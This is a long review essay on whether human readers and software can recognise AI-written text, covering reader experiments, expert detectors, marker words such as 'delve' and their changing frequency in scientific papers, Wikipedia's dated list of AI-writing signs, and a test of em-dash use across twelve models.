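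The result held up in a second experiment seven months later. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited another 654 Americans and used new scenarios, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Participants who were told nothing about AI assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human author. Molnar was most surprised that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect others of doing so.

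People can be much better at identifying a chatbot when they are warned that they might encounter one. Ramos describes a small study in which women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. Laboratory accuracy may therefore overstate how much AI text people notice in everyday life, because the experimenter has already made participants suspicious.

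### Familiar writers, longer texts and newer models

Almost every text in these experiments came from a stranger. The friend in Zhu and Molnar's scenario was imaginary, so participants had no earlier messages for comparison. Someone who has read a colleague's emails for years might notice a sudden change in style, so the results could understate how well people detect AI use by a writer they know. But familiarity might also make readers less suspicious, since Zhu and Molnar's participants thought that people close to them were less likely than the general public to use AI for messages.

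Most of the texts were also short. The profiles were 30 to 90 words long, the Czech passages about 100 and the German excerpts 200 or 300. Longer texts contain more evidence in principle, but readers may not be able to use it. In one study Ramos reviewed, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words in their own field and identified authorship correctly 54% of the time. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from length.

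Experimenters choose the proportion of AI-written texts, often 50%, which may differ from the proportion readers encounter elsewhere. The German lecturers were about 1.6 times as likely to call a text AI-written if it was than if a person had written it. If AI had written 20% of a pile of theses, a thesis that such a lecturer called AI-written would have only a 28% chance of being so. This assumes that lecturers would judge a different mixture of texts with the same accuracy, which is doubtful because the experiments on personal messages suggest that people's readiness to suspect AI depends on what they have been thinking about.

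The experiments also depend on each text having a clear author. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, deliberately used texts without one. He gave 21 people a chatbot for writing opinion pieces and warned some of them that a detector would check the result. Both groups submitted text written almost entirely by the chatbot. He then asked 251 judges to pick the human-written piece from pairs, and they chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The preference was statistically significant if every choice is treated as independent, but the judges chose repeatedly among only 41 texts, so a few persuasive ones could have produced it. In a normal experiment, where one label is correct, a preference like this could be mistaken for a slight ability to detect AI.

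Finally, the models are old by current standards. Milička and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was also the newest model family in the JudgeGPT experiment and in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment. Accuracy in *TURING* depended on which model had written the text, and newer models are not necessarily harder to recognise, so results for GPT-4o could overstate or understate how well readers recognise text from its successors.

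## Experiments with frequent AI users and trained readers

Some people identify AI text far more accurately than the readers described so far. The strongest evidence comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid freelancers, all native English speakers, to judge nonfiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half the articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these articles, a model wrote a counterpart from the title, subtitle, approximate length and name of the publication. The freelancers read the articles in random order and without titles, because these would have revealed the pairs. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining why.

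Five people judged the first batch of 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the five rarely or never used AI for writing. They correctly identified 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. This is little better than guessing, though their average confidence was 4.03. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was right about almost every article.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth reader. They recruited ten freelancers who often used AI, had edited its output and had edited or written professionally. Each recruit first judged five articles that at most two of the original readers had got right. Five recruits got at least four of these right and went on to judge the rest of the batch, and four of them reached the required 90%. Someone who guessed would pass the first test about 19% of the time but would almost never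 get 54 of 60 articles right, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The four successful recruits and the original editor, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, went on to judge four more batches of 60 articles. Nobody trained them or told them which articles they had got wrong. Across all five batches, their majority vote was right about 299 of 300 articles. The only error was judging an article by OpenAI's o1-pro, about the search for a hidden planet, to be human-written.

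### What an expert's verdict is worth

The vote hides large differences among the five experts. The table shows each expert's rates over all 300 articles, and the last column assumes a base rate of 20%. For comparison, the bottom row describes a reader with the 59% accuracy that Kalashnikova and colleagues measured, assuming equal error rates on human and AI texts.

| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of AI if the reader says "AI" |
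|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 14.5 | 78% |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 7.3 | 65% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 30 | 88% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 16 | 80% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 70 | 95% |
| Average expert | 86.9% | 5.6% | 15.5 | 80% |
| Reader with 59% accuracy | 59% | 41% | 1.4 | 26% |

The average expert is 91% accurate, compared with 59% for the other reader. For someone who has to act on the verdict, the difference is larger when measured by likelihood ratios. An "AI" verdict from the average expert raises the odds that AI wrote the text more than fifteenfold, while the same verdict from the other reader raises the chance from 20% to 26%.

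The individual ratios are rough. Expert 5 wrongly flagged two of 150 human articles, and a third mistake would have cut the ratio from 70 to 47. Expert 3 has the second-highest ratio despite missing four in ten AI articles, because the ratio measures only how strongly a verdict of "AI" indicates AI authorship. The first batch's results also overstate the group's accuracy, since Russell and colleagues used that batch to choose the experts. On the other four batches, the average hit rate was 85.5% and the average false alarm rate was 6.2%, for a ratio of about 14.

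The ratio can't be calculated for the majority vote because it produced no false alarms in 150 human-written articles. Its actual false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 2%, which would make the ratio about 50. All these false alarm rates come from professional, proofread American journalism. The experts might make more or fewer mistakes on essays by students or by people writing in a second language.

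### Paraphrased and "humanized" articles

In the second batch, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI articles, and the experts' average hit rate was 94%. For the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The researchers also had it use names from the human articles, because the experts had been spotting invented ones. The average hit rate was still almost 95%, with a false alarm rate of 4%. At its more lenient setting, the detector Binoculars caught 100% of ordinary GPT-4o articles but only 60% of the paraphrased ones.

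Paraphrasing may even have added signs of AI authorship, since a model that rewrites a text can introduce more of the words it overuses. The experts mentioned vocabulary typical of AI in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 69.8% for ordinary GPT-4o articles.

The last batch of articles tested whether AI could fool the experts when given the clues they looked for. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of those clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to o1-pro with sample articles. They told the model to write articles that a reader with the guidebook would think a human had written. The experts' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles, and four of the five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the AI ones. Pangram caught 90%, the commercial detector GPTZero 46.7% and Binoculars 6.7%.

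The experts found this batch harder than those figures suggest. They gave 15.1% of their judgments the lowest confidence rating, and Expert 1 wrongly flagged 23.3% of the human articles after flagging none in the second and third batches. Expert 3 called almost everything human and caught none of the AI articles. The test involved only 30 humanized articles and one humanizing method, which the researchers devised. A better method might fool more of the experts.

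### Which cues the experts used

Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the experts' 1,500 explanations into categories. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of them, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and quotations in 22.3%. The experts looked for particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy or uncommon word. The inexperienced readers also thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, and they took a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

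In these batches, some of the best readers treated a dash as weak evidence of a human author, which may surprise people who watch for em dashes as a sign of AI. According to Russell and colleagues, the experts believed that AI text is usually flawless and avoids dashes and ellipses. One expert listed dashes among the reasons for thinking that a person had written an article.

Two experts' mistakes match the cues they described, although people cannot always say how they reached a judgment. Expert 2 relied heavily on AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, which tends to overuse different words. In the batch with Claude's articles, this expert's hit rate fell from 96.7% to 80%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. Expert 3 took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author. Since o1-pro used them freely, Expert 3 caught only 16.7% of its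 ordinary articles, after catching at least 86.7% in each earlier batch.

Vocabulary also misled the experts as a group. When they mistook a human-written article for AI output, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

The majority vote could correct such errors because the experts noticed different things. Only Expert 1 picked up on names, although 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah. Expert 4 considered whether an article flowed and had a purpose, while Expert 5 looked for quotations that nobody would say aloud. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 99% of the time. If each reader were right only 59% of the time, the vote would be right 67% of the time, and less often if the readers shared mistaken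 ideas about AI writing.

A written list of the cues conveyed little of this skill, at least to an AI model of the time. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to judge the articles, its hit rate rose from 71.3% to 76%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 6.7% to 8.7%. It caught one of the 30 humanized articles. They did not test whether the guidebook helped inexperienced people.

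### Researchers reading in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found that readers could also detect AI text with high accuracy outside English. Their 19 readers judged nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages and were right 87.6% of the time on average. All were native speakers who studied or worked with language models. Six were final-year undergraduates with a year or two of research experience in detecting AI text, and the rest were master's students, doctoral students and postdocs. Wang and colleagues chose them to find the upper limit of human ability, and warn that others might do worse.

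Accuracy varied widely with the kind of text. It was 100% for Russian news, 99.8% for English summaries of peer reviews and at least 97% for Chinese student essays, but only 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% for Arabic tweets. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because it is common in their training data, and that tweets are too short to contain many clues. The reader recognised only 14.7% of GPT-4o's tweets in the Levantine dialect as AI-written. Sixteen of the 21 tests relied on a single reader, so some of the variation may reflect differences between readers.

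Most of the tests were also easier than what a teacher does when judging whether a single essay is AI-written. In 17 of them, readers saw a human text beside an AI text and had to pick the human one. Only the tests on Arabic tweets and Russian academic summaries, where accuracy was 80%, presented texts one at a time.

A common model of such choices can be used to make a rough estimate of accuracy on single texts from accuracy on pairs. It assumes that each text leaves an impression of how machine-like it is, and that these impressions follow bell curves of the same width but with different averages for human and AI texts. Under those assumptions, a reader who chooses correctly in 87.6% of pairs would correctly judge about 79% of single texts. If the reader mistook human texts for AI texts as often as the reverse, the likelihood ratio would be about 4, well below the average of 15.5 for the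 experts in the English study.

The readers relied on five broad differences:

- Human texts contained more concrete detail, such as names, dates and exact places.
- AI texts lacked regional, cultural and religious nuance.
- Human texts varied more in length, structure and emotion.
- AI texts had tidier formatting, with bullet points and bold type.
- AI texts in other languages sometimes slipped into English or a third language.

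The formatting difference may partly come from how the datasets were built, because collecting human texts can strip out their layout. To notice most of the other differences, a reader has to understand what a text says or know many comparable texts. But when prompts told the models to avoid these differences, the same readers' accuracy fell to 72.5%.

### Why other experiments find almost no ability

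Readers' experience with language models explains much of the disagreement between studies. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Guo and colleagues in which frequent users of language models identified ChatGPT's answers with more than 90% accuracy, while people with little or no experience scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. Most studies with near-chance results recruited members of the public, students or specialists in other subjects, and few of these participants would have qualified as experts under Russell and colleagues' rules.

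However, the experience has to be of the right kind. One of the four inexperienced readers in the English study worked in finance and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, but not for writing. In the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues, frequent AI users did no better than others. Working with words is not enough either, since the inexperienced group in the English study also included a writer and a copywriter. Knowing the subject is also not enough. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, professional running coaches often could not tell whether AI had written a half-marathon training plan, and seven university instructors performed close to chance at identifying AI-generated student questions.

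Seeing a lot of AI text online doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting it. Chein and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that more exposure to mixed human and AI content did not improve detection. Mean accuracy on Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026), three public tests of writing, speech and singing, ranged from 54.6% to 69.8% as of July 2026.

Even the right experience does not guarantee skill at detecting AI text, since only four of the ten experienced recruits passed the screening. Some of the other six may still have been better than the public, because the first test used unusually hard articles. But a teacher who edits with AI every day cannot assume they have the skill. Nor does confidence reliably indicate it, since the experts' average confidence in the first batch was 4.39, not much above the inexperienced readers' 4.03. Testing oneself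 on texts of known origin would be a better check.

Practice with feedback can partly substitute for experience. In the Czech experiment, reported in the preprint *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who received feedback judged 65.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for those who did not, and their confidence became a better indicator of whether they were right.

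That is still far below expert performance. Under the same bell-curve model, 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 1.2 for the group without feedback. These figures cover the whole session, including the first guesses, so they understate how well participants did by the end. Seventeen pairs is very little practice compared with editing AI text every day for months.

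Detection also depends on the type and length of the text. In the research by Chein and colleagues, 203 members of the public identified GPT-3.5's news articles only 57% of the time but its social media comments 78% of the time. Longer text gives experienced readers more clues. The articles in the English study averaged several hundred words, enough room for invented quotations, repeated sentence patterns and a neat conclusion, which a dating profile or a 100-word passage may lack. The extra text may help inexperienced readers less, since the surgeons scored 54% on full manuscripts.

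The experts also worked slowly. They had a week for each batch, could take breaks, and completed eight to 12 articles an hour. They also had to write a paragraph about every article, which may have encouraged them to consider several cues before deciding. On the JudgeGPT website, Loth and colleagues found that accuracy declined after about 30 items, when participants increasingly answered "fake", which the researchers attribute to fatigue.

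### Whether the skill lasts

The experts could also detect articles by most of the models that were new to them. Four of them had never used Claude, and three of those four caught at least 96.7% of its articles. OpenAI released o1 during the study, and four of the five experts caught at least 90% of the ordinary articles by o1-pro. The experts adjusted by looking for signs of a human author as well as signs of AI. For example, they noticed that journalists repeat the word "says" where a model varies it with "notes" or "explains".

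Those models are now about two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with text from 2026 models. Software can still recognise such text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had current AI models judge where texts came from. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each company's models must still leave traces.

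Some of those traces might be visible to people. When Desai and colleagues asked the models to explain their verdicts, different models mostly cited the same evidence, which matched features of AI writing identified in earlier research. But a model's explanation may not describe the real basis for its verdict, and software can use patterns too faint for any reader to notice.

Experts who judge content may stay good at recognising AI text for longer than those who look for words that AI overuses. In *StoryScope* (2026), a study of more than 61,000 stories, software separated human from AI fiction with a score of 93.2 out of 100 using only narrative features. AI stories tended to state their themes outright, link events neatly by cause and effect, and tell them in order. Changing these features takes substantial rewriting, whereas light editing or a new model version often removes surface signs.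 The study did not test whether readers could use the same features.

Further training can remove traces of AI authorship that prompting leaves. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Pangram flagged 97% of the texts that models wrote from prompts and examples, but only 3% of those by models trained further. The more AI-like Pangram rated a prompted text, the less readers with graduate training in creative writing liked it. Other college-educated readers were much less sensitive to this. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for 16.4% of that effect before the further training and almost none afterwards. The five experts in the English study judged only texts from prompted models, so their results do not show whether they could recognise texts from models trained further.

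## Measurements of how long signs in prose last

Some of the experts who recognised AI articles relied on particular words, which can stop being useful signs over time. Researchers measure how quickly this happens by counting words in large collections of dated documents. Most use scientific papers, which are plentiful and go back long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They look for marker words, which became much more frequent once people began writing with AI.

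### How researchers find marker words

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for marker words without deciding in advance which ones to suspect. They collected the full text of about 2.5 million papers published in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. They took the 20,000 most common English words and merged forms such as "delves" and "delved", which left 14,484. They then calculated each word's frequency in every year and fitted a trend line that could bend in 2022.

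After 2022, use of 796 words surged, use of 199 declined, and use of 71 rose and then dropped. "Establish" and "underscore" surged, while short, plain words such as "good" and "happen" declined. About 7% of the common words tested changed in trend, and readers mostly see common words. Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible, but they compare it with the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers.

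Many studies count words only in abstracts, because they are easier to obtain than full papers. In the computer science, mathematics and physics papers, Bekkerman and colleagues found that 20 of the surging words were about twice as common in abstracts as in the rest of the paper. That ratio barely changed between 2015 and 2025, so counting only abstracts makes these words look more common than they are in full papers but doesn't distort the trend.

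A change in word frequency after 2022 may have causes other than AI. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared papers on natural language processing from 2020 to 2022 with papers from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They found that 13% of the shared vocabulary had changed significantly in frequency, partly because the field had moved on to new methods. For example, "embedding" became rarer and "prompt" became more common.

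To separate style from subject matter, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used on their own writing. Papers from after 2022 favoured more elaborate words, such as "enhance" over "improve". Miletić and Falk attribute this shift to AI because GPT-3.5 had changed the 2022 passages in similar ways.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. It tested 17 markers that earlier research had identified in abstracts from many fields. Eleven of them more than doubled in frequency between 2021–2022 and 2024, while five ordinary connecting words, included for comparison, stayed flat or declined. The markers also rose in papers that never mentioned language models,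 so quoted chatbot text could not explain the increase.

The history of a single word can still mislead. "Tapestry", one of the 17, was most common at CHI in 1995, when researchers were writing about a software system of that name.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

In CHI papers, "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Authors submitted the 2024 papers in September 2023, so these were the first they could have drafted with ChatGPT. If they submitted the 2026 papers at the same time of year, the word's frequency fell from about nine times its 2022 level back to normal in two years.

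Bekkerman and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger collection. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Use of such words rose and fell most steeply in computer science, whose researchers adopted AI early, and changed least in mathematics.

"Delve" also rose and then fell in the 638,937 preprint abstracts that Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) tracked up to April 2026 in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*. Their main statistical test compares the slope of a word's trend before and after ChatGPT's release. A rise and a later fall largely cancel out in this test, so the change in slope for "delve" was not statistically significant. Researchers whose data ended in early 2024, however, could have concluded that the word was still spreading.

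The CHI figures give a rough estimate of how well "delve" distinguished AI text from human text at its peak. If AI wrote a fifth of the text in the 2024 papers and people kept using the word at its 2022 rate, AI text would have contained "delve" about 2.9 times per 10,000 words, roughly 40 times as often as human text. If those uses were spread randomly, the word would have appeared in about 6% of 200-word AI passages and one in 700 human ones.

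"Delve" would therefore have been strong evidence of AI, but 94% of the AI passages would have lacked it. By 2026 the word was no more common than before ChatGPT. If people's own use of it had not changed, finding it in a CHI paper would no longer have been evidence of AI.

### Markers that kept rising

Some markers have lasted longer than "delve". At CHI, "intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" rose and fell as "delve" did, but "underscore" rose from 0.12 uses per 10,000 words to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. "Emphasize", "nuance" and "enhance" also stayed common. In 2026, six of the 17 markers were still more than twice as frequent as they had been originally, down from 11 in 2024.

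Publicity may explain some of the difference. In a 2025 study summarised by Kosch and colleagues, *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta tracked marker words in academic writing. Several dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew that chatbots overused them, while others, such as "significant", kept rising. Scientists already used "significant" frequently, often in its statistical sense, so few readers would notice a small increase.

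Changes in a wider set of words fit this explanation. Of the 867 words whose use rose after 2022 in the papers Bekkerman and colleagues studied, only 71 (8%) had clearly dropped again by 2025. Most of the 867 are words nobody associates with AI. Famous markers seem to fade faster, although the comparison with the CHI study is only rough because the two studies used different collections and criteria. Earlier researchers also chose the 17 markers because their use had risen steeply, and words chosen at a high point tend to be less common later, whatever the cause.

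The trend in "underscore" is harder to explain by publicity, because the word is on many lists of AI words and still became more common at CHI. The trend also depends on the field. In the abstracts Hubarava and Ineichen studied, it turned strongly upward in medical preprints but did not change significantly in artificial intelligence, statistics or quantitative biology.

If publicity does shorten a marker's life, the markers most useful to readers tend to disappear sooner. "Delve" was useful because it was rare in human writing and easy to spot, which also made it easy to remove. "Significant" has lasted longer, but it is so common in human writing that finding it in one paper is almost no evidence of AI use.

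### When models change their wording

A marker can become less reliable because models stop producing it, writers delete it, or people start using it themselves. Word counts from published text combine all three effects. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) isolated the effect of the models by giving the same texts to older and newer ones. They had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 abstracts from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT, and suggest titles for them. The models were released between late 2022 and December 2025. Since the abstracts and prompts stayed the same, neither new research topics nor authors' edits could explain differences between the models.

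The newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate", so the hit rate of these words would have fallen even if no author had deleted them. In titles, newer models such as GPT-5 nano tended to favour "via" and "beyond" instead. The use of both words in the titles of real papers began to clearly exceed its earlier trend only in 2025.

Other words in real abstracts also became more or less common as the models changed. "Furthermore" rose sharply and then returned almost to its old trend. Every model except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured the word, and Geng and colleagues suggest that more authors may now be using GPT-5 nano or models like it. "Together" became rarer and then more common, probably because older models avoided it and newer ones favour it, so a reader who learned in 2023 that AI avoids the word would now have the rule backwards.

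The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in "delve" came from the models. Several of the models tested were small, cheap versions, which may not be the ones researchers use most. Something else may have caused the first drop, which Geng and Trotta dated to early 2024, because the next OpenAI model tested after GPT-3.5 wasn't released until July 2024. But OpenAI updated ChatGPT in between, so an untested version may already have used the word less.

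### When writers delete famous words

The best evidence that authors delete marker words is that use of these words fell soon after they became widely known as signs of AI writing, while use of less conspicuous ones kept rising. This evidence is indirect because the studies count words in published texts without comparing those texts with drafts. Publicity could also reduce a word's use through developers, who read the same articles about AI writing and may train a model to avoid it.

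Unlike a change of model, deletion depends on who is writing. A careful author can remove "delve" from a chatbot's paragraph in seconds, so the word remains mostly in the work of careless authors, and a low count is weak evidence of how much AI text people publish. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which FlowingData excerpted, cautions editors against treating the signs as the problem to be fixed, since removing them could make detection harder.

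People who write without AI may also avoid well-known signs of it, like the student at McGill who gave up dashes. This lowers the false alarm rate and can partly preserve a sign's value. Suppose that AI wrote a fifth of the text in the 2026 CHI papers and that human authors had halved their own use of "delve" to avoid suspicion. The overall rate of 0.06 would then mean that AI text still contained the word four to five times as often as human text. The published count alone therefore can't show whether the word is a worthless sign or a moderately good one.

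### When people adopt AI wording

When people adopt a word associated with AI in their own writing, the word becomes more common but weaker as evidence of AI authorship, as in the earlier example of the product reviews. Both adoption and greater use of AI raise the word's count in published papers, so a rising count does not show which is responsible.

Speech helps to separate the two. According to Kosch and colleagues, the podcast study by Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control to tie the rise of such words in speech to ChatGPT's release. To estimate what would have happened without an event, this method combines comparison series that moved like the real one before it. The gap between that estimate and the real series is the estimated effect.

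That is good evidence that AI has influenced how some people talk, but it doesn't show that the new habits last or that they have spread to every kind of writing. At CHI, "delve" was back at its old frequency by 2026, so any habit that authors had picked up from ChatGPT didn't show in the overall frequency. Wikipedia's advice page says that people adopt these habits slowly and unevenly.

Human writers adopting AI vocabulary could also explain part of the rise in markers that have lasted, such as "underscore" and "enhance". Miletić and Falk suggest that researchers who read a lot of AI text may come to imitate it unconsciously. Their comparison with GPT-3.5's rewrites cannot rule this out, because a human imitator and an AI editor would favour the same words.

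### Wikipedia's list as a dated record

Scientific papers take months to appear, whereas the volunteers who maintain Wikipedia's advice page see new AI text every day. The page sorts overused words into four periods and links each period to a generation of OpenAI's models, from GPT-4 to GPT-6. Comparing the lists shows roughly how quickly the overused words changed.

| Period | Words listed | Words remaining from the first list | Examples |
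|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 19 | 19 | "delve", "tapestry", "pivotal" |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12 | 7 | "pivotal", "fostering", "showcasing" |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4 | 1 | "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" |
| From mid-2026 | 13 | 0 | "quietly", "steady", "leverage" |

Only seven of the first list's 19 words appear on the second, and none appear on the last. The shortest list, for mid-2025 to mid-2026, also refers readers to a set of stock phrases about media coverage, so its length understates how many signs editors were seeing.

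The page's list of the commonest signs as of October 2026 contains no individual words. It names:

- formatting marks from markdown
- AI-written edit summaries, the short notes that explain a change to an article
- disclaimers about which sources are available
- vague statements that one thing is connected with another
- stock phrases stressing that the media have covered a subject

Some of these are strong signs mainly because of where they appear. Wikipedia has its own formatting code, so markdown looks out of place there, but it would mean little on a programmers' forum. The stock phrases about coverage often echo Wikipedia's rules on which subjects qualify for an article. A teacher who applied the October list to student essays would be using signs that editors collected from a very different kind of text.

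The page also records opinion, and its evidence is uneven. Its only source for the latest word list is one blogger's review of a ChatGPT model. The volunteer editors warn that the periods have no sharp boundaries. They can revise the earlier lists at any time, so the lists show what editors thought in late 2026 about text from 2023, which may differ from what they noticed at the time.

Wikipedia's list does not always match the CHI papers. "Underscore" disappears from the list in mid-2025, yet it was more common at CHI in 2026 than in 2024. "Showcasing" stays on the list until mid-2026, although "showcase" had faded at CHI by then. According to the Wikipedia page, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, still overused "underscore" in 2026, and one of the page's examples from July 2026 contains "underscoring". Which words remained common seems to have varied with the model, the writer and the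 kind of text.

### Why there is no single half-life

A half-life, the time a quantity takes to fall by half, is useful when the quantity shrinks at a steady rate. The frequency of "delve" at CHI fell by a factor of more than ten in two years, halving every seven months on average. That describes how fast people stopped using the word in published papers, but its value as a sign of AI authorship may have fallen faster or slower. The frequency of "underscore" was still rising, so it has no half-life so far.

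The data support a few rough estimates of how long signs last. "Delve" stood out in CHI papers for about two years. On the advice page, 12 of the 19 words listed for the first period were missing from the list for the second, which suggests that many words stayed typical of AI for little more than a year. However, volunteers compiled those lists by judgement, and editors can remove a word when they find a better example.

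Signs other than vocabulary have lasted for very different lengths of time. Early chatbots often warned that their knowledge ended at a certain date, and the page dates this sign to 2022 and 2023. It dates the overuse of em dashes from 2022 to September 2026, about three years longer. The evidence for that end date is thin, since the page gives no source for its claim that the newest models increasingly avoid dashes altogether. It also cites a July 2026 analysis in *The Economist*, which found that Claude was the only current model to use more em dashes than professional writers.

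Dash use has followed a different pattern in scientific papers. Kosch and colleagues counted every character used as a dash between words, because scanning often turned one kind into another in older papers. The total never exceeded 1.41 per 1,000 words from 1982 to 2025, then jumped to 2.08 in 2026. They treat the 2026 figure as provisional because it comes from a single year. But em dashes also became more common after ChatGPT's release in all four of Hubarava and Ineichen's collections.

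These findings can all be true. Researchers wrote the 2026 papers before September 2026, with whatever models they had at the time, so a sign can still be spreading through published papers after the newest models no longer produce it. People also keep using old models, which is why Wikipedia's editors still see em dashes. How long a sign lasts depends on how quickly a particular group of writers changes tools, which a reader of an anonymous text can't know.

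### Structural habits that have lasted

Hubarava and Ineichen found that several changes in sentence structure had continued into 2026, so the decline of famous AI words does not mean that AI's influence on prose has faded. One measure was the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, which is the length of the longest chain of words in which each depends on the one before. Clauses nested inside other clauses make the tree deeper. The deepest tree in an average abstract was stable or growing before ChatGPT, and afterwards it shrank in all four collections. Lists of exactly three items also became more common, although the change was small in medical preprints.

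Some plain words have also been lasting signs. "Across" increased more consistently than any other word Hubarava and Ineichen tested, and its growth persisted, unlike that of "delve". The word also ranked near the top in a different analysis by Kosch and colleagues. They trained software to distinguish CHI papers published in 2021–2023 from those published in 2024–2026 using only 157 function words, such as "of" and "this", which reveal little about a paper's subject. The software achieved an AUROC of 0.864, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The same test on papers from before and after the start of 2014 gave only 0.581, so ordinary language change seems too slow to explain the recent result.

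"Across", "while" and "beyond" had become more common, and "of", "a" and "is" had become rarer. Authors were packing more into each noun phrase, for example by writing "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface". *Beyond Via* links part of this pattern to AI, since most of the models it tested used "the" and "of" less often when they rewrote abstracts, and both words have become rarer in real abstracts.

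AI may not have caused all of these changes. Words in CHI papers began to get longer around 2021 or 2022, before any author could have used ChatGPT. The conference also nearly tripled in size and attracted new authors, who may write differently. Hubarava and Ineichen avoid attributing any individual change to AI. Bekkerman and colleagues found no significant break in the variety of vocabulary in any of the five disciplines they studied. The changes they measured in how computer science papers are organised continued trends that began before ChatGPT.

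Even if AI is responsible, most of these changes would not help someone reading a single text. Readers are unlikely to notice, for example, that "of" has become slightly rarer. The software that separated the two periods used whole papers, typically about 11,000 words long, and it identified when they were published, which is easier than identifying who or what wrote them.

The habits recorded on Wikipedia's advice page are easier to see. Its examples of shallow commentary, in which a sentence ends by explaining why a fact matters, run from June 2023 to July 2026. The contrast "not X, but Y" has also lasted, partly in the reverse order, "Y rather than X", which the page says recent models use especially often. A reader searching for the old wording would miss it. The page gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't provide a hit rate or a false alarm rate for these habits.

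## Tests of which traces remain when the visible signs go

Some signs disappear as soon as a user asks a model to avoid them. In February and March 2026, Freeburg tested how far this is true of the em dash.

### Em dashes in twelve models

Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set with no instructions on style. For a second set, Freeburg told the models to use flowing paragraphs without markdown, headings, bullet points, bold type or lists, but did not mention dashes. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

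| Model | Company | No style instruction | Told to write plain paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.5 | 0.0 |
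| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.0 | 0.0 |

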